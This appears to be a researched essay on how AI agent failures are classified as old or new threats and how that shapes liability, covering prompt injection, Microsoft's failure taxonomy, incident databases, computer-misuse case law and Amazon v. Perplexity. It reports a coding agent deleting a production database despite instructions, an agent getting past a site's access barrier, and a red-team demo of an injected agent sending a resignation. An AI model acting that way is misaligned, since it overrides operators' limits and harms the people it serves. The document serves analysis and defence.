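# Old or New Threat: How the Classification of AI Failures Shapes Responsibility and Response

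## What makes an AI failure count as an old or a new kind of threat

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email, running code or paying a bill, rather than only producing text. When an agent causes a loss, somebody has to describe what happened before anybody can decide who pays for it, which team repairs the system or which law applies. They may use a familiar label that is older than AI agents, such as phishing, fraud, hacking or user error, or a novel label that treats the failure as a new kind. Novel labels include "goal hijacking" and "loss of control". Loss of control means that an AI system acted outside the limits its makers or operators set, without a human attacker directing it.

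In a hypothetical case, a manufacturing company uses an AI agent to handle its incoming bills. An email from a supplier's address contains ordinary text along with instructions that a person reading it would not see. The agent follows the hidden instructions and pays a false invoice for $40,000.

Four descriptions fit the facts of this case, and each points to different parties. The finance director may call it phishing, which points to the criminal who wrote the message and, if the criminal is never found, to the company's own fraud controls. The company's lawyer might prefer to call it a software flaw, which points to the firm that built the model or the email tool. Calling it a configuration mistake points to the staff who let the agent pay bills of that size without a second signature. Calling it an agent failure points to the model's own behaviour and so to the company that trained it,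 though that company may reply that nobody could have expected this.

The developer is the company that builds the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into a product or process (here, the manufacturer), and the user is the person the model acts for, perhaps a clerk in the accounts department. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which contains the working rules of a public archive of AI failures, defines "deployer" more broadly, to include ordinary users and even attackers.

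Prompt injection means getting an AI system to do something its user did not ask for by placing instructions in content the system reads. Social engineering means deceiving someone into giving access, information or money, and phishing is social engineering by fraudulent message. The invoice email is prompt injection, but it is also phishing only if software can count as the "someone" being deceived.

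Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. A common ground for liability is negligence, which means that a party failed to take reasonable care and harm followed. Negligence depends heavily on foreseeability, or whether a reasonable party could have expected that kind of harm. Classifying a failure as new can therefore affect who is held liable. A deployer that should have foreseen a fraud looks careless, but it may look only unlucky if the fraud had no precedent.

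### Four things "new" can mean

People who call a failure new often mean that it caused harm through a new mechanism. In the invoice case, ordinary language worked as a command to a payment system. Fraudsters have long sent false invoices, but the older ones worked only if a person believed them.

People who call an AI failure new may also mean that the actor is new. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In one from July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Engineers accidentally wiped production databases long before coding agents existed, so this kind of loss is old. It is unusual, though, that a program chose the step that caused the loss without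 an attacker prompting it. The registry holds 92 records of failures without an adversary.

Scale and speed are a separate measure of whether a threat is new. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, came out in January 2026, and according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, people had created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. Within the first week, over 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and passwords. The marketplace for add-ons contained 336 malicious ones, some of which stole credentials while posing as trading bots. Leaked passwords and malicious downloads are among the oldest problems in computer security, but here they appeared within days. By this measure, the $40,000 payment is unremarkable unless the same email works on every other company that runs the same agent.

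Finally, a failure can be new in the sense that existing rules do not clearly cover it, even when nothing about it is technically new. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send data out of a company without the user clicking on anything malicious. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm, because nobody documented a harmed customer. Whether such an event is an "incident" depends on the definition in force, since some laws count only harm that has happened. In the invoice case, fraud law readily covers whoever wrote the email, but it is much less clear how payment rules written for human customers apply to a transfer that an agent started.

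A failure can therefore be new in one of these senses and old in the other three, and two people who disagree about whether it is new may agree on the facts. Specialists who advise the US government seem comfortable treating the risks of AI agents as both new and old. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the AI standards centre (CAISI) at the US standards institute (NIST), notes that some risks of agents, such as weak authentication, overlap with those of other software. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among the commenters that agents present novel security threats, and equally wide agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. An old precaution can also work against a new mechanism. For example, requiring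 a second signature on large payments, an old accounting control, would have stopped the false invoice.

### Microsoft's grid of agent failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, made the most explicit attempt to sort agent failures into old and new. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) places 27 failure modes in a grid. It draws on interviews with outside practitioners, tests and design reviews, and consultation across Microsoft.

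One axis of classification separates security failures from safety failures. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, as when an attacker changes the system's goal. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society at large, for example by giving one group of users worse service than another. The other axis separates novel failures from existing ones. Novel failure modes are unique to agents, and nobody has observed them in generative AI systems that are not agents. Existing failure modes also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents, because an agent can act on its errors.

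| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 entries, among them loss of an organisation's knowledge and agents that put their objective before users' safety | 6 entries, among them agent compromise and agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7 entries, among them false statements ("hallucinations"), amplified bias and misinterpreted instructions | 10 entries, among them prompt injection through outside content, incorrect permissions and memory poisoning |

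"Novel" here means new in comparison with other AI systems, not with the history of business, crime or computing. Under novel safety failures, for instance, Bryan and colleagues describe an organisation that hands its financial record-keeping to an agent, loses access when the supplier goes out of business, and discovers that nobody on the staff knows how to produce the accounts. Firms that outsourced their bookkeeping already ran that risk. Agent impersonation, in which a malicious agent passes itself off as a legitimate one, also has many precedents in ordinary networks.

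A single event can also fit more than one category in the grid. In another of the novel safety scenarios, an agent that must keep adding entries to a database runs short of storage and deletes the existing entries to make room. The Replit deletion, which came three months after publication, looks similar. But someone could as reasonably classify it under misinterpreted instructions or incorrect permissions, both of which are "existing". Under the first classification, the fault lies in the model's priorities, and under the second, in its reading of an instruction. Under the third, it lies with whoever gave a coding agent permission to delete live data, probably a different team in a different company.

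A failure classified as "existing" can still be serious. Bryan and colleagues classify cross-domain prompt injection as existing, but they also call it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. The term is their name for instructions that reach a model through an outside source, such as a document or an email.

In June 2026, after twelve months of testing agents already in use, Microsoft added seven categories to its list of AI failures. The categories are new to the list, but the failures they describe vary in how new they are.

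The strongest claim of novelty concerns agentic supply chain compromise. Agents take in plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions from third parties, and a tampered component can change an agent's behaviour through plain-language instructions, without any malicious code. Microsoft calls this a novel failure mode, reasoning that no such target existed before agents began reading these descriptions. But the name links it to an older threat, since attackers have corrupted software suppliers for years. A related category, abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to outside tools), exists because of that standard. In 2025, 99 published vulnerabilities concerned software for the protocol.

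Visual attacks on computer-use agents are partly an old threat and partly a new one. These agents operate a computer through its screen, and content that looks innocent to a person can carry instructions for the agent. Microsoft says the category has no meaningful precedent in the first version of the taxonomy, but this is a fairly weak test of novelty. It also says these agents expose models to attack patterns that formerly targeted humans.

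Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent misrepresents its identity or permissions to another agent that does not check them. Microsoft notes that this mirrors the older "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges he lacks on his behalf. The difference is that the deception is in natural language. In session context contamination, an adversary introduces material early in a long session that biases the agent's later actions. Capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals its tools or internal structure, had mostly embarrassed chatbot makers. With agents, it shows an attacker how the system is laid out.

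The remaining category is goal hijacking, where instructions that seem to belong to a legitimate task redirect the agent's goal without taking over the agent completely. Microsoft added it because the first version had not clearly separated the means of an attack from its aim. The $40,000 email fits this description well. A security analyst using the grid in 2025 would have filed it under an existing failure, but from June 2026 the analyst could file the same email under the new category.

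### New compared with what

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described prompt injection as "still a relatively new class of vulnerability" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The term dates from 2022. His baseline was SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web page acts as a command to a database. He considers it a misleading guide to prompt injection.

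David C and Microsoft do not contradict each other, because they use different baselines. Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft asked whether AI systems had the weakness before they became agents, and they did. David C was writing for people with long experience of securing websites, many of whom had never encountered the weakness. An auditor would compare the manufacturer's loss with the history of false invoices, and by that baseline it is very old.

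The right baseline depends on what one wants to decide. An engineer looking for a repair has good reason to care about the mechanism. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company in the manufacturer's position could have known, which changes as soon as somebody publishes a warning. A deployer whose agent paid the invoice in 2026 would have trouble claiming surprise, because Microsoft and a national security agency had both already described the problem in public. The vulnerability could still be a new class in David C's sense, but that would do little to excuse the deployer.

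### Why incident databases keep several taxonomies

Archivists of AI failures ran into this difficulty early. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counted 1,505 records in the first and 2,249 in the second in June 2026. When the AI Incident Database introduced its first complete taxonomy, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that it did not offer "one canonical source of truth". Reasonable parties would have good reasons to classify an incident differently, so the database would support several perspectives.

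The AI Incident Database now hosts three sets of categories, according to its *List of taxonomies*. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. The third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts events by subject and by cause, which includes the entity responsible (human, AI or other), the intent and the timing.

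The false invoice fits easily into the harm categories as a financial loss that has occurred. In the technical categories, it is a failure of the model to keep its user's instructions separate from a stranger's. The original disagreement returns under the MIT scheme, because a human wrote the hidden instructions on purpose, but an AI system sent the money without intending to defraud anyone. An editor could enter the incident as "human, intentional," which describes a fraud, or as "AI, unintentional," which describes a malfunction.

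Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this plurality is mostly harmless, because taxonomies of cause and of harm address different questions and an archive can use several together. They worry more about conflicting definitions of "incident", because a legal definition determines whether a company must report an event. Their argument is sound for differences between taxonomies of cause and of harm. It is less reassuring about disagreements within a single scheme, such as those over the "entity" field, where choosing an answer comes close to finding fault. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks that categories describe incidents without blaming the parties, and it is hard to see how a field for the responsible entity can fully comply.

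Atherton and McGregor try to limit the problem with editorial rules. They call an AI system "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, but they warn editors that this does not make the system solely responsible or prove a defect. They treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping lenses. The invoice case fits at least two, because an attacker exploited an unsafe permission and the system acted contrary to its task. Their rules also tell editors to call a system an "agent" only if there is evidence beyond a vendor's marketing that it carried out consequential steps through tools or delegated authority.

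Reasonable people disagree partly because facts are missing. Most records rely on press reports and public documents, which seldom contain the technical details. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, regard some uncertainty about cause and extent of harm as unavoidable, so the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme lets editors mark a cause as "known" or "potential". Classification is also slow. When the paper was written, editors had applied that scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents, and the harm scheme to 214.

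More facts would not settle everything, because a single failure usually has several causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (what the agent encountered while working) and cognitive errors, such as a misunderstanding, which come closest in time to the harm. For the manufacturer, these might be an email tool that did not screen incoming text, the malicious email itself, and the model's mistake about whose instructions it was reading. Each explanation would be correct, but an investigator who stops at the email tool would assign the repair to a software team, while one who stops at the malicious email would assign it to whoever filters the company's mail.

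Categories with distinct definitions can also overlap in practice. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into the risk categories of OWASP, a software security organisation, and checked samples by hand. The models' "prompt injection" labels were right 93% of the time, but their labels for "hidden context exposure", in which a system reveals its concealed instructions, were right only 31% of the time. One reason is that attackers often extract those instructions to write a better injection, so one incident involves both categories. When the models sorted 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had already classified, they reproduced 26% of the labels. These figures measure model errors more than disagreement between people, but people would also have trouble sorting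 incidents that involve both categories.

The registry of agent failures comes closer to capturing the human disagreement. Kumar and colleagues had to decide for each record whether the agent acted, was the target, or only produced output that a person acted on, and they flagged 113 of the 487 records as debatable. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, but that figure ranges from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are classified.

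The classification can also affect what engineers test. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker triggers every one. A developer who thinks of agent failures as attacks, and tests accordingly, could ship an agent that passes all 1,054 cases and still deletes a customer's database without any attacker involved.

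## Computer intrusion: from the Prestel case to AI shopping agents

In the 1980s, when hobbyists began entering other people's computer systems over the telephone, courts first had to choose between old and new labels for computer failures. Prosecutors could charge only existing offences, and the available ones covered forging papers, deceiving people and damaging property.

### The Prestel case

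Prestel was an information and messaging service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. Subscribers logged in with a ten-digit number and a password. In late 1984 and early 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's numbers and passwords to explore the service. One set belonged to a Prestel engineer, whose password was reportedly 1234. Among other things, they got into the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox.

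Britain had no offence of entering a computer without permission. A fraud charge fitted badly because English courts took deception to require a human mind, and the pair had fooled only a machine. Prosecutors chose the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, which covered forgeries intended to fool machines. Its definition of a "false instrument" included a disc, tape or other device that stored information electronically. The prosecution argued that the false instrument was the part of Prestel's computer that briefly held the borrowed number and password while the system checked them.

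A jury convicted both men, and the judge fined Schifreen £750 and Gold £600. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1987, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld that decision in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon reasoned that recording or storing information means keeping it for an appreciable time so that somebody can retrieve it later. Prestel's computer held the password only for a moment before erasing it. The charge was also circular, since it required the same machine to be both the forged document and the thing deceived by it.

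In the Court of Appeal, Lord Lane had called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act that did not fit them. He thought the two men had got into Prestel by a trick, that this was not a crime, and that only Parliament could make it one.

Parliament did so two years later. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, recommended new offences in 1989, and Michael Colvin, a backbench MP, introduced the bill that became the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Heavier penalties apply to people who do this to commit a further crime or who alter data without permission. The Commission argued that computer systems needed protection whatever the intruder's motive, so the basic offence resembles trespass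 more than forgery or fraud. Gold and Schifreen knew they had no permission and would probably have had no defence to such a charge in 1985.

### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

Congress had already passed the first US computer crime law in 1984, after a House committee cited the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. In 1986 Congress expanded the law into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The CFAA made it an offence to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby cause damage or block legitimate use, if the resulting losses were at least $1,000.

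On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread by exploiting bugs in two common programs, one that carried email and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used arrangements that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their machines falsely report one, so Morris had it copy itself anyway after every seventh such report. This was far too often, and machines filled with copies and stopped working. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the Internet. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing it, but the network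 was too clogged to deliver them in time.

A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA in 1990. On appeal he argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991) disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. Congress had chosen the word in 1986 to protect people who access someone else's files by accident, and had not repeated it in the phrase about damage. This reading decided the case, because Morris had clearly meant to enter the computers but not to crash them.

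Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, because he had accounts on computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network could use the email and lookup programs. The court replied that he had not used those programs for anything related to their intended function. He had found holes in them that gave him a special way in, and the worm went on to computers where he had no account. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

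The conviction established who was to blame, but it did not repair the damage. During the outbreak, programmers at several universities had taken the worm apart and shared fixes, often by telephone because many sites had disconnected from the network. No organisation was responsible for coordinating this work. Within weeks of the outbreak, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which had funded the Internet's forerunner, set up what became the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports at all hours, put victims in touch with experts, told software makers about flaws and published warnings.

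DARPA treated the worm as the first of many similar emergencies. Officials would have left the matter with the FBI if they had seen only a crime, or passed it to the maintainers of the two faulty programs if they had seen only bugs. CERT became the model for response teams in other countries and in large companies, and so for the teams that now receive reports about AI agents.

### Does new technology need its own law?

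Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, gave the best-known argument against new legal categories in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Courts have decided many cases about horses, involving sales, kicks and veterinary care. Easterbrook thought a course collecting these cases would be shallow, because students learn more by studying contract, property and negligence and then applying them to horses. He made the same argument about computers, and warned that legislators are especially prone to error when technology is changing quickly.

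Easterbrook was defending general principles, whereas the Prestel prosecutors stretched the nearest statute to cover a new machine. Their defeat is therefore less of a counterexample to his view than it looks. The law that eventually worked rested on a very general principle, that people may not enter where they lack permission. The Morris court likewise relied on ordinary notions of intent and consent. But Easterbrook's view fits criminal law less well, because judges are not supposed to create crimes by analogy, as they can when extending contract or negligence law to new situations. Legislators had to write the principle into a criminal statute before it could help, and in Britain they did so too late for the Prestel case, which had prompted the statute.

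Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical world or a computer system is built. The architecture of cyberspace is software, which people can rewrite, so a government or a company can often control behaviour by changing code instead of prosecuting anyone. This fits both cases rather well. A better password on the engineer's account would have kept Gold and Schifreen out more reliably than any statute, and patches to two programs did more against the next worm than Morris's probation. Lessig's argument is less useful for deciding whether a particular person is guilty, as the courts had to.

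The criminologist Peter Grabosky, who focused more on offenders than on rules, argued in *Virtual Criminality: Old Wine in New Bottles?* (2001) that computer crime is mostly familiar crime in a new medium. Motives such as greed, revenge and curiosity have hardly changed, and crime still needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. Gold and Schifreen fit this description easily. Morris is harder to place because, although his curiosity was an old motive, no earlier prankster could have disabled thousands of machines in a night by misjudging one number. Grabosky accepted that the technology changed the reach of crime. CERT is close to what he meant by a guardian.

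### The cost of a broad new offence

A new offence can also be too broad. In 1996 Congress replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", which now covers practically any machine connected to the Internet. The key phrases, "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access", stayed vague. If a website's terms of service determine what its users may do, anyone who breaks them might be committing a crime.

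Prosecutors tried that theory against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false MySpace profile to deceive a teenage girl, who later killed herself. No offence obviously fitted the cruelty, so they charged Drew with computer crime, relying on MySpace's ban on false profiles. British prosecutors had used forgery law in much the same way in the Prestel case. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours in 2008, but the judge threw out the verdict the next year.

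The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A man cooperating with the FBI had paid Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database that Van Buren was entitled to use for his work. By six votes to three, the court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, and not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. Justice Barrett wrote that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people, including an employee who reads the news on a work computer against company policy.

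British judges had met the same difficulty under the Computer Misuse Act. In 1997 the Divisional Court held that two police officers had not broken it by obtaining vehicle details from the Police National Computer for private reasons, though the House of Lords later criticised the reasoning. In both countries, prosecutors had used a statute written against outsiders to charge insiders whose misconduct already had other names, such as corruption or breach of duty. In *Van Buren*, the justices compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but they did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

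### Amazon v. Perplexity

That point matters for AI agents because they often enter a website with the customer's permission but against the owner's wishes. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for users. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of its site. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, so Amazon could not tell it from a human shopper. Kerr's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) asked whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime when a customer wants an agent's help but Amazon objects.

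PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts Amazon's complaint, which describes something like a break-in. Amazon told Perplexity not to deploy Comet in its store, and on 19 August 2025 put up a technical barrier around customer accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, later sent a formal demand to stop, and sued in November under the CFAA and its Californian equivalent.

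Perplexity answered that its users, not the company, had accessed Amazon. It also said the suit was an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon was building its own shopping agents. In Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Perplexity calls Amazon's theory an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress aimed at "breaking and entering".

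Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' consent. The appeals court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, a commentary on the March ruling, objects that Chesney ignored the novel questions of whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with borrowed credentials, and whether the user's own wishes should count.

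The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on 17 March and heard argument in June. Much of the dispute was over analogies. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon said that Perplexity could no more disclaim access than an arsonist could blame the postman for delivering a mail bomb. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

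On 4 August 2026 the three judges cancelled the injunction, for reasons set out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which covers people and companies but not software, so someone other than the Assistant must have accessed Amazon's computers. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a system or a part of one. Comet runs on the user's own machine. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, and then the user's browser contacts Amazon. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several allies explained in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the help of a tool.

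The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they feared Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent. They acknowledged that almost no case law dealt with AI agents, then decided the case by putting the Assistant in a very old category, as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They limited the holding to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs.

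This reasoning relies too heavily on whose machine sends the request. Most copies of the Morris worm were also sent from computers that belonged to other people, and nobody thought those people had broken in anywhere. The difference must be that Comet's users, unlike the owners of infected computers, had asked the software to act. But then the ruling should depend on who directs the software, and Perplexity's servers direct much of it. The judges found that the Assistant depends on both the user's directions and Perplexity's instructions. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do for their users, and to treat a company as the one acting if it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. A developer that ran its agent's browser on its own servers would have a weaker claim to the ruling's protection.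 The ruling is even less helpful for an intrusion that a model carries out without a human attacker, because there is no user to whom a court could attribute the access.

Calling the agent a tool also moves responsibility to the customer. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Amazon's more appropriate remedy may be against users, because a principal is generally liable for what an agent does on his behalf. Amazon had in fact suspended some customers' accounts before reversing course. In a footnote, the judges confirmed that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shopper who breaks those terms risks a closed account or a contract claim, which is much milder than a hacking charge. (Whether the shopper has authorised a particular payment is a separate question.)

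On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It had described Perplexity in court as a familiar kind of intruder, but now it also stressed what was new, warning of "potentially destructive AI agents" and their "rogue actions", according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September.

Amazon then turned to contract and code, two alternatives to hacking law that Lessig's account would suggest. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta has said that Muse cannot see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's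 and OpenAI's agents as well.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that also relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depends on a factual account of how Comet works, so evidence against that account could revive the hacking claims. Those claims are still before the district court, because the appeals judges decided only that the claims were unlikely to succeed.

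## Hidden instructions in an email: software flaw or scam

The manufacturer's agent paid a $40,000 invoice because it followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in an email. Specialists agree that this is prompt injection, but they disagree about which older problem it resembles. Many web developers liken it to code injection, a software flaw that programmers learned to fix long ago. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre prefers to treat it as a confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its privileges for an outsider. OpenAI compares it to social engineering. Each comparison suggests a different remedy and a different party to hold responsible for the lost money.

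### Code injection

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named prompt injection after SQL injection. SQL is the language that most programs use to query databases. For example, a shop's website might look up a customer's orders by taking a command ("find the orders of the customer called ...") and adding the name a visitor types into a box. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database receives a single string of text, cannot separate the programmer's part from the visitor's, and carries out both. An attacker can use this to copy or change the whole database.

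*Phrack*, a magazine for hackers, published an early account of SQL injection in 1998. According to David C, such attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer tools, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

Programmers fix this flaw with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs. The database works out the structure of the command before any name arrives, then treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like SQL. If a visitor types an attack, the database just searches for a customer with that text as a name. Nobody has to recognise malicious text, so attackers gain nothing by rewording it.

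Because this repair is easy, reliable and well known, a firm whose website is still vulnerable to SQL injection has skipped a standard precaution. If prompt injection were the same kind of flaw, the manufacturer could expect the maker of its email tool to repair it, and could blame that company if it didn't.

David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect such a repair. In one of his examples, recruitment software asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the software's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. It has no equivalent of the blank, so developers cannot reserve part of the sequence for data alone.

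Developers can still make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise their instructions, marking outside text as untrusted, or scanning it for suspicious content. David C thinks some of these measures are worth having, but all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He especially distrusts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against products whose makers promise to stop injection altogether. His claim is that no defence is guaranteed, so a model might resist nearly every attack and still have no protection as dependable as a parameterised query.

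Another security researcher, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, locates the problem in the same place. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that one could even call it "a feature, not a bug". He said traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted, whereas AI browsers let a page's content shape what they do. An agent that ignored everything it read would be safe from injection but unable to do tasks such as processing an invoice.

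If David C is right that no complete fix exists, the email tool's maker can be careless for designing the tool as though there were one, but not for failing to provide it.

### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, alongside the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

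The compiler had carried out a customer's request using a permission it held for another purpose, which is not a malfunction in the usual sense. The usual repair is to make a program handle each request with the requester's permissions. The compiler would then have tried to write to the billing file with the customer's permissions, and failed.

An AI agent closely resembles the compiler. The manufacturer's agent is allowed to read mail and make payments. The stranger who wrote the email is allowed to do neither, so he uses the email to get the agent to act for him. David C argues that, while programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, a model cannot reliably keep track of whose instructions it is following. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed. If one does, the worst outcome is whatever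 the attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use.

To limit that outcome, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Nobody would give a random correspondent access to the payment system, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not have it either. Under this rule, the manufacturer's agent could read the invoice and prepare a payment, but something else would have to release the money. Conventional software should enforce such limits, because a second model could be confused in the same way. He also suggests recording the agent's actions, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection and the failed ones may expose them.

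Some risk will remain after all this. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, the agency advises that it may not be a good use for a language model. Web developers rarely had to consider giving up a database because of SQL injection, since they could fix the flaw.

The advice is sound, but following it makes agents less useful. People buy them largely so that one system can read a message and act on it, and the privilege rule forbids this whenever the message comes from a stranger. A manufacturer that follows the rule strictly still needs a clerk to approve payments. If it ignores the rule, the confused deputy label draws attention to that choice. The manufacturer looks responsible because, as the deployer, it decided what the agent could do. The model's developer receives fairly little blame, because the label implies that confusability is a known property of models, which deployers have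 to design around as architects design around the weakness of glass.

### Social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the public, defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes the company's defences for its Atlas browser, which has an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. It predicts that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", will probably never be fully solved.

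To find weaknesses before criminals did, OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent. The attacking model could try an injection in a simulator, examine the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. In one demonstration, a user with a malicious email in his inbox asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent his resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the browser's model to resist the attacks found this way.

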